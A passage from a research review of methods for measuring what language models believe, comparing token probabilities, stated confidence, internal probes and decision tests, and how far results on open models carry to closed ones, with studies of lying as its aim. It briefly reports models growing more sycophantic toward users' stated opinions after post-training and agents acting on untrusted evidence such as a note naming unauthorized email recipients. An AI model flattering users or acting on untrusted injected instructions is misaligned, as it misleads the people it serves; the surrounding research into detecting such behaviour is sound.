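Other training methods also affect the confidence scores that models give. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), a change to the reward in training on human feedback made the model choose the top score of 10 less often. *LoVeC* (2025) found that the probabilities of the tokens for different scores followed the order of the scale after RL, partly followed it after DPO, and hardly followed it after SFT. That comparison used only one correct and one incorrect sentence, but it suggests that the difference between an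 "8" and a "9" may be more meaningful in some models than in others.

### Internal signals that don't reach the text

Two models could hold the same information about their own accuracy and report it differently. Miao and Ungar looked for such information in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of the prompt and fitted two linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from that state. One predicted how often the model would answer the question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state when asked only for a rating.

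In the base version of Qwen, the probes explained up to 55% and 85% of the variance on new questions. The directions they used in the model's internal space were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction). Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the result is surprising only because the two quantities ought to be closely related. Sets of ten directions for each quantity were also about as far apart as random sets.

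They then steered the model's stated confidence. For each question, they took the difference between the internal states that led to high and to low ratings. They averaged these differences into one vector and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state while it wrote a new rating. A vector computed on base Llama moved the tuned Llama's average rating from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%. The prompt asked only for a rating, so the steering didn't affect the model's answers. Training that changed the internal state in a similar way could shift stated probabilities by tens of points and leave the token probabilities of the answers almost unchanged. However, stating confidence and solving the problem aren't completely separate, because stronger steering also made the model less accurate when it had to do both in one response.

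Instruction tuning may have had such an effect on two of the three models. Without steering, the tuned versions of Llama and Qwen both gave average ratings of 88%. The base versions averaged 45% to 52% for Llama and 60% to 67% for Qwen, depending on the dataset. Mistral's average barely changed. The comparison is rough because Miao and Ungar also report a second set of unsteered averages for base Llama, of only 19% to 24%.

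Results from published checkpoints are more mixed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests OLMo 2 7B on a task that requires keeping track of information in the prompt. SFT raised the rank correlation between a probe's predictions and the model's own probabilities from 0.37 to 0.67. In a separate RL run that trained an Olmo 3 model to write code, the model's accuracy on the task fell from 0.59 to 0.51 over 2,400 steps, while the accuracy of a newly fitted probe showed no clear trend. Output can therefore get worse while the information remains available inside the model, though the lack of a clear trend doesn't prove that the information stayed the same.

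Miao and Ungar's results may not hold for larger models. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B does use an internal assessment of its answer when it writes its confidence. Researchers can't run either test on a closed model, so they can't tell how much its written confidence reflects its internal assessment.

### Reasoning before the answer

A model asked whether 7,919 is a prime number might give "True" a probability of 0.6 straight away and 0.99 after testing possible divisors. Both readings accurately describe the model, one before it has done the calculation and one after. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that reasoning can break calibration for a related reason, since a model can't anticipate how its answers will be distributed when they depend on work it hasn't yet done.

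Comparing a probability stated after reasoning with a token reading taken without reasoning can ruin a correction map. Suppose an open model states 95% after reasoning, and the token reading without reasoning is 60%. The map will then reduce 95% to 60%, as if the model had exaggerated, when it had worked out the answer. The researcher should therefore take both the stated probability and the reference after the reasoning.

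Turning reasoning off doesn't undo the effects of training either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* suppressed the written reasoning of Olmo 3 models and found that their answers became less accurate but no more varied, so the loss of diversity was in the parameters. A logprob from a GPT model with reasoning turned off would presumably also show the effects of the model's RL training.

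Even the arrangement of requests in a prompt can matter. Miao and Ungar compared a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating with one that asked for a rating and then a solution. In Qwen, the internal directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 with the first prompt, but as low as −0.63 with the second. They call this contamination by reasoning, but the request for a solution must have been enough to cause the change, because they recorded the internal state before the model had written anything. The open and closed models should therefore get the two requests in the same arrangement.

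### What is known about a closed model's training

The training of many open-weight models is only partly public, because the parameters don't reveal the training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces stated confidence to particular training examples, and mainly uses OLMo models because their pretraining and post-training data are available. A researcher studying a closed model knows a few training settings from its documentation and has to treat most of the rest as unknown.

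| Possible difference | What an outside researcher knows | Measures it could change most |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | OpenAI documents it as the default for several GPT-6 models | Sampled frequency and stated probability |
| Sampling temperature | OpenAI doesn't let developers set it when reasoning is on, and the value in use is unknown | Sampled frequency |
| Training on confidence reports | Unknown in detail | Stated probability |
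| Data and order of the training stages | Unknown in detail | Token probability and sampled frequency |
| Instructions added by the provider | Invisible in the returned text | All of them |

The unknown temperature makes a sampled frequency harder to interpret. With reasoning on, the temperature affects every token of the hidden text, and no simple formula can undo that effect.

A provider's hidden instructions could change one measure without changing another. For example, an instruction to express uncertainty cautiously might lower the stated probabilities but leave one-word answers unchanged. On an open-weight model, the researcher writes all the instructions, so they can try several plausible ones and see how much the agreement changes. These tests can show which text-only measure is least sensitive to such instructions, but they can't identify the instruction a provider uses.

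Some closed models also appear to have had training that open ones lack. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests whether adding "right?" to a question makes 106 language models more likely to agree. Some recent frontier models resisted this, but the published checkpoints of four open training pipelines showed no detectable resistance at any stage. Post-training made the models from all four pipelines more likely to agree with an opinion the user had stated. For OLMo 3.1 32B, DPO alone raised that effect from 19 to 42 points. The researchers suggest that the frontier models went through an additional training step, but can't tell what it was.

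This matters when researchers put a claim in the user's turn and ask the model to rate it. If the open models tend to agree with the user and the closed model doesn't, a map fitted on the open models will lower the closed model's ratings too much.

Open checkpoints can still give a rough idea of how much training alone can change agreement. A researcher could test the base, SFT, DPO and RL versions of one OLMo model on the same statements and fit a separate correction map to each. All four share the same pretraining, so differences between the maps would come from post-training and from how each version responds to the prompt. If the maps differ by more than the study's tolerance, the researcher has little reason to trust any of them on a model whose training is unknown. Similar maps would be encouraging, but only for the kinds of training in that pipeline. When calculating the prediction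 interval for a new model, the researcher should count the four checkpoints as one family.

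## What happens when the comparison is carried to closed models?

The most direct test of transfer would be to fit a correction map on open-weight models and compare its estimates with a closed model's token probabilities. Instead, one of the closest studies tests whether advice about methods still holds for newer models, and others use one model's scores in place of another's. Their results give some idea of how well a correction map might transfer.

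### A ranking of methods that stopped holding

Hsiao found that the usual preference for token probabilities no longer held when newer GPT models graded text. The same study tested stated confidence on ten closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In the main experiment, a model reads a source document and decides whether the document supports a claim. This is quite different from reporting a factual belief, such as one about the Great Wall, because the answer depends mostly on reading the evidence in the prompt, not on what the model learned in training. The results therefore show how models state confidence, but not whether the number they give matches a belief.

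Hsiao's baseline prompt asks for "True" or "False" and a confidence from 0 to 100, and describes what each range means. The full prompt adds a warning and a debate. The warning begins "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and tells the model to look for reasons it might be wrong. In the debate, the model argues for "True", then for "False", and then decides, all in one reply.

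The table shows, as percentages, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported claims) and the calibration error of the stated confidence. Hsiao calls the first five models pre-2025 and the others post-2025, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025, so the dividing line is around the middle of that year.

| Model | Group | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, full prompt | Calibration error, baseline | Calibration error, full prompt |
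|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Older | 81.3 | 80.2 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| o1 | Older | 80.6 | 79.2 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Older | 81.7 | 79.3 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Older | 81.3 | 80.1 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Older | 80.7 | 78.0 | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Newer | 82.4 | 83.0 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Newer | 81.3 | 81.9 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Newer | 80.9 | 82.0 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
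| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Newer | 81.5 | 82.7 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Newer | 83.3 | 83.0 | 13.1 | 11.2 |

The full prompt improved calibration for all ten models. It lowered the older models' accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points and raised the newer models' accuracy by 0.7 points. These changes in accuracy are small, but the difference between the groups reappeared when Hsiao repeated the test on six of the models with almost entirely different examples.

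To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Hsiao added the parts separately. One of the outcomes was *spread*, which measures how evenly a model uses the confidence scale:

Spread = (1/√B) Σ_b √q_b

Here B is the number of equal ranges the scale is divided into, and q_b is the share of replies in range b. With ten ranges, spread is 100% if the model uses all of them equally and about 32% if every reply falls in the same range. The table shows the average changes in percentage points, with the older models first in each cell.

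| Change to the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning added to baseline | −0.7 / 0.0 | −4.5 / −3.6 | +18.9 / +11.6 |
| Debate added to baseline | −0.8 / +0.3 | 0.0 / +0.2 | +6.1 / +2.1 |
| Free reasoning added to warning | +0.4 / +0.4 | +0.1 / +0.4 | −2.5 / −3.1 |
| Debate added to warning | −1.0 / +0.6 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +3.0 / +0.5 |
| Warning and debate added to baseline | −1.8 / +0.7 | −4.5 / −3.1 | +22.0 / +12.1 |

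Nearly all the improvement in calibration came from the warning. The debate mostly increased spread, whereas free reasoning reduced it. Hsiao attributes the reduction to the model building a case for one side and becoming more certain of it.

A wider spread could help with belief measurement, since a correction map can't separate statements that get the same number. But spread doesn't show whether the extra values mean anything, and a model that chose its confidence at random would score 100% on spread. Lower calibration error is also weak evidence, because telling an overconfident model to be less confident tends to bring its numbers closer to its accuracy whatever it believes.

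The warning also tells the model that it is especially overconfident when it answers "False". This would be a problem in a study of lying, because it could push the model towards "True" and make it seem to believe false claims. A researcher who borrows this prompt should probably remove that sentence and then test the rest of the prompt against token probabilities on open-weight models.

The warning's effect also varied by model, with increases in spread ranging from 6 points for one model to 30 for another. A correction map fitted on models that react strongly to the warning could be badly wrong for one that hardly reacts.

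In the comparison with token-based scores, the four GPT models graded summaries for consistency, on which human experts mostly agreed, and for coherence and relevance, on which they agreed less. The token-based score held up better on the more subjective ratings in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A researcher who chose a method by testing GPT-4.1 could therefore have chosen the worse one for GPT-5.4. But this comparison covers only four models and three kinds of rating.

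### An open model's scores in place of a closed model's

Chlenski and colleagues test the simpler strategy of using an open model's scores in place of a closed model's. They ask whether two models make similar predictions and whether those predictions change in similar ways when part of the input is missing.

For a yes-or-no question about a passage, let ℓ be the log-odds of "true" against "false". The match in predictions is the squared correlation (r²) between two models' values of ℓ over 3,270 questions. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and computed

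Δℓ_i = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without sentence i)

The match in responses is the r² between two models' values of Δℓ_i over all the deletions.

In a constructed example, two models read a passage about the Great Wall, and both give log-odds of −3 to the claim that the wall is visible from the Moon. When the researcher deletes a sentence about what astronauts have seen, the first model's log-odds rise to −0.5 and the second's to −2.9. The models made the same prediction from the full passage, but the first relied on the deleted sentence much more than the second did.

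Chlenski and colleagues ran five models themselves, four from the Qwen 2.5 family and Llama 3.1 8B. They used six others through APIs and treated them as closed: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick. The three Llama models in this second group are open-weight, so only half of the group is actually closed. The researchers left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because they had no token probabilities for those models.

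| Pairs of models | Match in predictions, lowest / median / highest | Match in responses, lowest / median / highest |
|---|---|---|
| Two open models | 0.174 / 0.650 / 0.795 | 0.089 / 0.399 / 0.561 |
| One open and one "closed" model | 0.097 / 0.669 / 0.845 | 0.031 / 0.404 / 0.555 |

Open models matched the "closed" ones about as well as they matched each other, which is encouraging. However, the medians combine the GPT and Gemini models with the hosted Llama models, so they can't show how well open models match the truly closed ones.

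The gap between predictions and responses comes mostly from agreement on the answers. As described earlier, predictions matched much less closely among questions with the same correct answer, and even less closely among those both models got right. The median match in responses stayed at about 0.43 for "True" and "False" questions alike. Among questions both models got right, it was 0.559 for "True" and 0.508 for "False", well above the match in predictions.

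When the change to the prompt is small, matching predictions are weak evidence that the responses will match. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the match in predictions was 0.719, but the median match in responses was only 0.168.

The results for changed instructions matter most for studies of lying. Chlenski and colleagues took 400 examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another and replaced the general instructions with ones written by an automatic optimizer. The average match in predictions rose from 0.385 to 0.480, but the match in how far the new instructions shifted each prediction was only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a match of 0.84 in predictions under these instructions but less than 0.10 in shifts.

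A pressure prompt also changes a model's instructions. If two models react so differently to ordinary instructions, a researcher can't assume that pressure will change Claude's answers the way it changes a Llama model's. But the optimizer was trying to improve accuracy, and an explicit instruction to lie might have larger effects that are more similar across models.

### Why another model can predict which answers are right

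In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) used token probabilities from Llama 2, an open model, as confidence scores for answers from GPT-4 and Claude, which did not return token probabilities then. They tested this on up to 250 multiple-choice questions from each of 12 datasets.

A good confidence score lets a model skip the questions it would get wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy when it answered only the questions with the highest scores, and averaged that accuracy over every possible share of questions answered. With random scores, the average would equal GPT-4's ordinary accuracy of 73.5%. The table also gives AUROC, which is 0.5 for random scores.

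| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B's token probability | 82.1% | 0.66 |
| Weighted average of the two | 83.4% | 0.70 |
| Weighted average, with GPT-4's confidence taken from repeated samples | 84.6% | 0.74 |

Shrivastava and colleagues show that Llama's probabilities help predict which of GPT-4's answers are correct. They conclude that a weaker model's probabilities can estimate a stronger model's internal confidence, but their experiment doesn't show this, because they had no GPT-4 probabilities to compare with Llama's.

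Their explanation is that the same questions are hard for both models. GPT-4 was more likely to be right on questions that Llama 2 70B got right, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation was 0.19 for the smaller Llama 2 13B, which was generally a worse stand-in.

One model's confidence can predict which answers another model gets right because both find the same statements hard, even if they don't share beliefs about those statements. Suppose two models judge 100 true-or-false statements, half easy and half hard. Each model answers 95% of the easy ones correctly and guesses on the hard ones, and their errors are independent. If the first model's confidence is 0.95 on easy statements and 0.50 on hard ones, it separates the second model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78, even though the two models give the same answer on only half of the hard statements.

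In the 2023 experiment, the confidence score for GPT-4's answer was Llama's probability for Llama's own answer, even when the two answers differed. If Llama gave option B a probability of 0.95 and GPT-4 chose C, the method gave GPT-4's answer a confidence of 0.95. That number may be a sensible guess about whether the question is easy, but it can't measure how strongly either model believes C.

Llama's probabilities were also least useful on questions about common misconceptions, which are most like the Great Wall claim. Their AUROC for GPT-4's answers on TruthfulQA was about 0.54, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's stated confidence. Shared difficulty gives little information about false beliefs that only one model holds.

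Part of the improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions, so its scores couldn't rank those questions against each other. Giving Llama's probabilities a weight of only 0.001 raised the average accuracy to 83.0%, close to the best result for a weighted average without repeated sampling.

### An intermediate test on closed models with logprobs

Before using a correction map on closed models that return only text, researchers can test it on closed models that also return some token probabilities. They fit the map on open-weight models, apply it unchanged to text-only scores from a model such as GPT-4.1, and compare the results with GPT-4.1's logprobs for "True" and "False". If the error is much larger than it was on open-weight model families left out of the fit, the map probably shouldn't be used on a text-only model such as Claude.

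Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, carried out a simpler test of this kind on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They studied whether AI agents act on evidence they aren't supposed to use, rather than what the agents believe. In one example, an assistant has to email a contract to Alice. Its prompt contains a trusted directory entry and an untrusted note that names other recipients.

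On open-weight models, the researchers computed the score of the correct action under every combination of eight pieces of evidence, which takes 2⁸ = 256 prompts. From these scores, they estimated how much each decision depended on combinations that included unauthorized evidence. The full method can't be used on the closed models because their APIs don't return the probability of a chosen text.

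Liao and colleagues selected 120 decisions in which the open models had shown either high or low dependence on the unauthorized evidence. They asked the closed models whether the evidence supported a proposed answer, with the unauthorized evidence present and then with it removed, and measured how much the difference between the logprobs of "yes" and "no" changed. If the open models' results transferred, the change should be larger for the high-dependence decisions.

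| Model | Average change, low-dependence decisions | Average change, high-dependence decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.976 | 3.690 |
| GPT-4o | 1.454 | 1.410 |

The open models' scores separated the two groups for GPT-4o-mini but not for GPT-4o. This result comes from the two prompt wordings that worked reliably. Including a third wording reduced the gap for GPT-4o-mini to 0.40. The researchers give no intervals for these averages, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to chance. Other closed models they tried either rejected requests for logprobs or returned none that were usable.

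The failure on GPT-4o has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o may depend on evidence differently from the open models, or the yes-or-no question may be a poor substitute for the original measure. The second explanation has some support, because when Liao and colleagues switched to yes-or-no questions on two open-weight models, the new estimates of dependence correlated with the original ones at only 0.73 and 0.76. Researchers who have to simplify a measure for a closed model should therefore use the same simplified version on the open models, so that they can tell whether a failure comes from the change of model or the change of measure.

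Missing logprobs can also distort the test. Hsiao lists at most 20 alternatives per token for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but only 5 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although one forum user reported receiving 20 from GPT-5.4. Different spellings of "True" could fill most of a list of five. In Chlenski and colleagues' experiments, the hosted models omitted 0.2% to 9.4% of the answer scores on yes-or-no questions and 13.5% to 51.0% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

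An answer tends to be missing when the model is almost certain of the alternative. Dropping these cases leaves mainly the statements the model is less sure about. Filling them in with an extreme value is no better, since the median match in responses between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165 when Chlenski and colleagues did that. The safest course is to report how many cases are missing and treat each as a limit on the probability instead of an exact value.

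Passing the test on one or two models is also fairly weak evidence, because a prediction interval based on a few open models is wide. In the earlier constructed example with six open models, text scores were too high by an average of 0.8 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If closed models' text scores were too high by an average of 1.6, with the same standard deviation, a closed model would still fall inside the open models' prediction interval about 88% of the time.

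A successful test may not apply to newer reasoning models. GPT-4o doesn't reason before it answers, and GPT-5.4 returns logprobs only with reasoning turned off. The test would therefore support the map only for answers given without reasoning, and many people don't use the newest models that way. Models can also change quickly, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which reacted differently to the full prompt in Hsiao's results, came out only eight months apart.

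Failure is more informative than success. GPT-4o, like an open chat model, writes its answers without hidden reasoning. If a map fails on GPT-4o, there is little reason to expect it to work on a model that differs more from open chat models.

### Should researchers extrapolate to closed models at all?

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that closed models are unsuitable for most research on what language models do and why. They describe a "versioning problem", in which a provider can change a model without notice, so a result may hold only for the days when researchers collected it. For example, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognizing prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

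A closed model's service may also include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software, and outsiders can't tell which part caused a given behavior. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. Finally, text alone leaves out information that researchers need. Michaelov and colleagues also point out that the probability a model writes out has no guaranteed relationship to the probability it assigns to the same answer, which is consistent with the weak agreement found on open models.

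How serious these problems are depends on the claim.

| Claim | Is a closed model sufficient? |
|---|---|
| A system can do something at least once | Yes |
| A model generally behaves in a certain way | Only if the versioning problem is solved |
| One model behaves differently from another | Only if the credit assignment problem is solved too |
| A model's behavior reveals how it works | Only if the missing information is also available |
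| A certain internal mechanism causes the behavior | No |

By this standard, researchers can show that a closed model sometimes produces text that is misleading or contradicts its other statements. A lie rate is a claim about the model's general behavior, so estimating one requires at least a fixed version of the model. It also requires a measure of belief, which raises the problem of missing information again.

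People already use closed models and want to know whether they lie, so there is a case for cautiously extrapolating from open models to closed ones. Chlenski and colleagues recommend that researchers measure how well an open model represents a closed one for the specific behavior they want to study, instead of assuming it. In one case this worked fairly well, when they used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer.

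Qwen's predictions were right 82% of the time on the third of questions where a single sentence strongly supported its answer. Chance would be right 29% of the time, and choosing a sentence by its word overlap with the question would be right 63% of the time. On the remaining questions, Qwen's predictions were right only 47% of the time. The pattern was similar for all six models that the researchers treated as closed, so they could tell in advance from Qwen's behavior which predictions were more reliable.

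They also found that Qwen's predictions about the other models were no better on questions where Qwen was more confident of its answer, and the same was true of Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher who extrapolated only from the open model's most confident answers would therefore not have made better predictions. Researchers could learn this only by testing the predictions on models with logprobs.

In Hsiao's experiments, the warning about overconfidence reduced calibration error on all ten closed models, which came from three companies and included three versions of Claude. This is another limited success, because the size of the reduction differed across companies and a correction map depends on that size.

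These results address only part of the objection. Even a map that worked well on GPT-4.1 couldn't show whether a provider had updated Claude or added an instruction to its prompt. Recording the date and exact version helps limit the claim, but it doesn't keep that version available to later researchers.

The credit assignment problem seems less serious for a study of lying. If the question is whether a service deceives its users, the hidden instructions and filters are part of what the researcher wants to study. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could evaluate a closed system as a complete product if its version were fixed, as long as they didn't claim to know why it behaves as it does. But a correction map fitted on bare open-weight models is poorly suited to this purpose, because it describes models without those instructions and filters. Trying several plausible sets of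 instructions on the open models, as suggested earlier, would reduce the mismatch but not eliminate it.

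## What can be checked on the closed model itself?

Researchers can compare Claude's stated probabilities with its decisions, but not with its token probabilities. The first comparison needs only text, so it works the same way on open-weight and closed models.

Suppose a researcher offers a model a bet that gains 4 points if the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and loses 1 point if it isn't. If the model's probability that the wall is visible is p, the bet's expected gain is 4p − (1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above 0.20. The model should therefore accept the bet if p is 0.84 and decline it if p is 0.03. If it states a probability of 3% and then accepts, at least one of the two replies is a poor guide to its belief.

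Offering the model fixed odds is safer than asking it to name its own. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers to questions about causes, although 67% of all its answers were right. It seemed to misinterpret the odds, and across the models tested, the odds had no consistent relationship with other measures of confidence.

### Does a decision reveal more than the stated probability?

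In many decisions, a researcher doesn't know what the model is trying to achieve. A model that recommends treating a patient with a 10% chance of disease may simply regard a missed case as much worse than an unnecessary treatment. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require any assumption about these preferences. If the stated probability p captures everything the model believes about the outcome, the decision should add no information about the outcome once the researcher knows p:

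P(outcome | p, decision) = P(outcome | p)

In a constructed example, a model states a 30% probability of heart disease for each of 200 patients. It then diagnoses the disease in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 30 patients in each group have the disease, the diagnoses add no information to the stated 30%. If 45 of the diagnosed patients and 15 of the others have it, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated 30% leaves out.

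To measure how much the stated probability leaves out, Yamin and colleagues trained two random forests, which make predictions by averaging many decision trees. One predicted the outcome from the stated probability alone, and the other from both the probability and the decision. They compared the mean squared errors on patients not used in training. In the constructed example, knowing the diagnosis would reduce the error by 11%, from 0.210 to about 0.188.

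The data came from four medical tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used a specialist's probability models of childhood fever and infant crying. For each task, the researchers drew 200 patient descriptions with known outcomes and presented each one to the model five times. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither reply could influence the other. For the decision, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

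| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the decision | 95% interval | Lowest to highest over four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | −0.1% to 18.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.9% to 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | −3.5% to 22.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 5.0% to 30.1% |

A separate statistical test detected information in the decisions that was missing from the stated probabilities, for all 16 combinations of task and model. So no model's stated probabilities fully captured what it used to decide, although the gap was fairly small for GPT-5. The gap also depended on the subject, since adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 16.3% for heart disease but only 2.1% for fever.

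A correction map can't fix this problem. Yamin and colleagues used isotonic regression to adjust the stated probabilities to match the outcomes better, but the decisions still carried extra information in all 16 combinations, and the estimated amount rose in 15 of them. It may have risen because isotonic regression often gives neighbouring values the same estimate, which discards information. A map from stated probabilities to token probabilities can't add the missing information either.

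A model that stated random probabilities and decided at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shift with the stated probability. As the probability of disease rises, the model should move towards the options that are worth more if the patient is ill. Decisions clearly shifted this way in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, which allows decisions to change without any shift towards those options. Llama 4 Scout violated even the weaker version on fever.

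They proved that text-only evidence of this kind can't establish more than these two conditions unless the researcher knows the model's preferences. If both hold, the model's replies are indistinguishable from those of a roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities, but the model may still believe something else.

Other researchers check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) combines a model's judgments about related events into expressions that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). Yamin and colleagues similarly compared a model's direct estimate for a patient with a weighted average of its estimates for each possible value of a missing detail. The models were often inconsistent, and those that did well on the decision tests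 didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model's stated probabilities can therefore match its decisions without being consistent with one another.

A model can fail the decision test without withholding information, because the probability it states varies from one reply to the next. Two patients who both get "30%" might correspond to underlying beliefs of 0.20 and 0.40. The model would diagnose the second patient more often, so its decision would add information that the noisy stated number missed.

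### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder allow for this noise by treating the stated probability as one imperfect measurement of a hidden degree of belief. They ask whether that single degree of belief can explain all of a model's answers about a case.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts whether the average response was higher in condition A than in condition B. Each case had 16 prompts, all asking the model to reason before answering.

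| Type of prompt | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Give a number between 0 and 1 |
| Rating or range | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 10% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 otherwise |
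| Decision with stated costs | 4 | A missed case costs 9 times as much as an unnecessary screening |

The last three types are versions of the same decision. If the gain or the cost ratio is r, the model should say yes when its belief is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

Let z be the hidden belief about a case. The statistical model assumes that the stated probability varies randomly around z, and that the chance of a "yes" on decision j follows

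log-odds(yes) = a_j + b_j × log-odds(z)

where b_j is positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The constant b_j determines how sharply the decision depends on belief, and the model says yes half the time when the log-odds of z are −a_j / b_j. For example, if a_j is 4.4 and b_j is 2, it says yes half the time at a belief of 0.10 and 84% of the time at 0.20.

Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants on some of the cases and tested the predictions on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports, so they never used an answer to help predict itself.

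They measured success with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers. The index was much lower for less capable models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible relationship between belief and answers, barely improved the predictions.

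When Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants for the best models without one domain, or without one of the three versions of the decision, they could still predict the missing answers with an AUROC near 1. This makes it less likely that the statistical model had merely fit the particular prompts.

For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, counting only performance above chance. Chance is a concordance of 0.50, so if the other answers gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share recovered would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. For weak models the share was much lower, and the full set of answers didn't predict their behaviour well either.

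High concordance shows that the answers order cases consistently, but not that the model uses probabilities on the scale a researcher would expect. To check the scale, Smolin and Wilder compared the belief at which a model switched to "yes" with the threshold in its instructions. Among the three models they show, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models' thresholds depended on the version of the decision, and were often higher for accepting a bet than for an equivalent decision about a threshold or costs.

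The study also supports the idea that noise explains part of the earlier failures. When the researchers replaced a single stated probability with the inferred belief, the capable models' decisions added little information about the true outcomes, and the average relative violation was below 5%. However, the inferred belief drew on all 16 answers, including the decision being tested. The 5% figure also isn't comparable with the error reductions in the medical study, because it comes from a different formula.

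The results for some of the weaker models may slightly overstate their coherence. The analysis kept a case only if a program could read all 16 answers, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and 81% for Gemma 3 4B. If the unreadable answers came mostly from confusing cases, the answers in the remaining cases would look more coherent than those in the full set.

A model's belief can also differ between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then state a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the passages. A belief measured in a new conversation may therefore differ from the one the model had reached when it made a claim. It makes sense for a study of lying to average the probabilities from several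 new conversations and to be careful with claims whose average is near 50%.

### Models that don't act on their stated confidence

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less coherence. They gave open and closed models exam questions and let them either answer or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. With confidence c, a model should answer only if

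c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

At λ = 10, this means answering only when it is at least 91% confident.

The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, their decisions followed this rule only 12% to 62% of the time at penalties of 10 or more, depending on the model. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer barely helped. Their stated confidence was still informative. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule to it themselves, GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

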